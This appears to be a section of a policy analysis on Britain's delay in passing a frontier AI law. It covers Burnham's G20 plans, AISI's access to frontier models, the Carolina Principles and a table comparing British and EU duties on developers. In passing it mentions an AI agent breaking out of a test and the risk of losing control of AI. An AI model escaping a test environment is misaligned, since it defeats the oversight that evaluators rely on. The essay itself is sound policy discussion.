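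Britain's refusal to sign probably hurt its ability to bring governments together more than its lack of a frontier AI law did. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the country does not appear to have passed a replacement, but it still convened ministers and signed both declarations. If the reported account is right, Britain did not sign the September declaration for fear of annoying Washington, and the same fear may have helped keep the AI bill out of Parliament.

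### Rules that others copy

The safety framework is Britain's most successful contribution to AI safety policy abroad. At the Seoul summit, which Britain hosted with South Korea, companies promised to publish these frameworks, and California and the EU have since built their rules around similar documents. Britain helped establish the idea but has not put it into law, so a government that wants a statute to copy today has to look to the EU, California or New York.

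Delay did more damage to Britain's claim to lead on AI safety than to anything else. Had ministers introduced the narrow bill in February 2025 and passed it in six months, its first duty could have applied that November, two months before California's law and nine months before the European Commission could enforce the EU's rules. It would probably have been the first law to give an established government testing body a right to examine frontier models. Moving the bill from late 2024 to early 2025 would have lost almost none of this advantage. Dropping it in June 2025 did much more harm, because the EU published its Code the next month, California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and by May 2026 Britain could no longer be first.

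Australia's plan to make independent evaluation compulsory shows that there was some demand for such a law, though other countries might not have copied one as modest as Britain's. If companies can comply through the international network, as an Australian parliamentary committee suggested, Australia may use British testing methods under a law that Britain did nothing to shape.

### Influence over developers

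AISI's findings have led developers to repair safeguards, which few other public bodies have achieved. Britain has had less success in getting developers to hand over what it asks for. On 22 September Burnham's office said officials had made clear to AI leaders that Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times article *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. Two days later the public learned of the White House's request to withhold such models from AISI.

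A British statute would probably not have overcome that request. The request still damaged Britain's standing, because every other government could now see that AISI's access depended on Washington. Reuters had already reported concern that Anthropic's earlier refusal showed the limits of Britain's cooperative approach (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

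### Burnham's programme

Burnham set out his ambitions at the United Nations on 22 September, hours after President Trump told the same assembly that worries about AI were a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) offered Britain as an "honest broker", saying it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU and works with China, India and Brazil. He promised to use the G20 presidency to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, and welcomed Norway's initiative without joining it.

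Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he announced four guardrails and a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He also offered other countries AISI's expertise, and AISI is to publish proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. He hopes the leaders will agree the "Manchester Compact" at the following summit, on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

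The table compares his guardrails with what British law required of frontier developers on 4 December 2026, and with the EU's rules for the most advanced models.

| Guardrail | British law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | No specific duty; the AI clause in the cyber bill is not yet law | Developers must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control |
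| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | No general duty, though companies must report breaches of personal data | Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | No right of access for AISI or anyone else | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Offences for particular abuses, such as sexual images of children | Developers must reduce risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons |

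British law goes furthest on the last guardrail, but even there it mainly forbids particular abuses. On the other three, Burnham is asking the G20 for safeguards that Britain has not imposed on developers itself. Ministers could start with incident reporting, since Chatham House reports that they were considering making it compulsory in October.

Britain has also backed a lighter approach to regulation. A few weeks before Burnham's speech, every G20 member endorsed the "Carolina Principles", a non-binding American text that favours sector-specific rules and discourages new regulatory bodies for AI (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said countries had agreed to avoid entirely new AI regulations and write rules only for "novel" situations, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt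 lighter AI regulation*. Ministers could have reconciled the narrow bill with the principles fairly easily, because it needed no new regulator and an agent that breaks out of a test is arguably novel. The new regulator that the Commons business committee wants would be harder to reconcile with them. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles formally in Miami, just before Britain takes over the presidency.

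Few people seem to know what the compact will look like. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham will probably avoid any big move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act. That is hard to reconcile with putting an international agreement ahead of a British law.

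### Mediator or rule-maker

One defence of the delay is that Britain is a better mediator without a law of its own. American officials have no British statute to resent, and nobody can accuse ministers of trying to export their own rules. The Bletchley summit fits this account, since Britain had no frontier AI law in 2023 and the United States and China both signed the declaration.

It has some foreign support too. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said he would be very happy to see Britain's G20 presidency take up the Finnish and Norwegian call, because the G20 is more focused than the United Nations (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*). He wanted Britain's help even though it had neither signed his declaration nor passed a law.

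France is the main counterexample to this argument. The EU's duties on frontier developers already apply there, yet the American treasury secretary attended Macron's meeting and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, so a domestic law evidently does not disqualify a host. Britain's restraint also did little to win over Trump, who responded to Burnham's call for global principles by attacking a "globalist scheme". Britain did get a new defence partnership with the United States on AI, and AISI regained access to models in October, but nothing suggests that either depended on Britain having no frontier AI law.

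The opposite view is that a law at home would make British proposals more credible. Britain could show other governments how the rule works, instead of having to explain why it had not accepted the same burdens. Burnham's favourite precedent, the response to the 2008 financial crisis, supports this. He reminded the United Nations that the G20 agreed principles after the crisis "which everyone implemented at home", but Britain had acted before it asked others to. Gordon Brown's government announced a rescue of British banks in October 2008, and the eurozone and the United States adopted similar plans within a week. When Brown hosted the G20 the following April, he could point to that rescue.

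The Week reports that the Guardian also drew the comparison with Brown, and another with Harold Macmillan as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan, however, had British nuclear tests he could give up.

There is little evidence that the missing law has damaged Britain's credibility abroad. Støre did not mention it, and neither did the Canadian and Norwegian governments in their agreements with Britain. The complaint comes mostly from British MPs and campaigners, who want the law for other reasons as well. Even a rival bid for leadership rests on different grounds. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes that the EU organise the AI middle powers to pool money and research to build models, and it includes Britain as a likely partner.

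Foreign leaders may not have had to ask yet. While the compact is only an idea, they lose nothing by encouraging Britain, and they want AISI's help whatever Parliament does. The question will become harder to avoid during 2027, when negotiators have to decide how each country will carry out the agreement. The EU can point to duties already in force. If Britain waits for the Manchester summit before introducing a bill, its first duty would not apply until August 2028, even on the faster timetable. Ministers could publish a draft bill before the summit and adjust it to fit whatever the G20 agrees. That would at least show other governments what Britain was prepared to require of developers.
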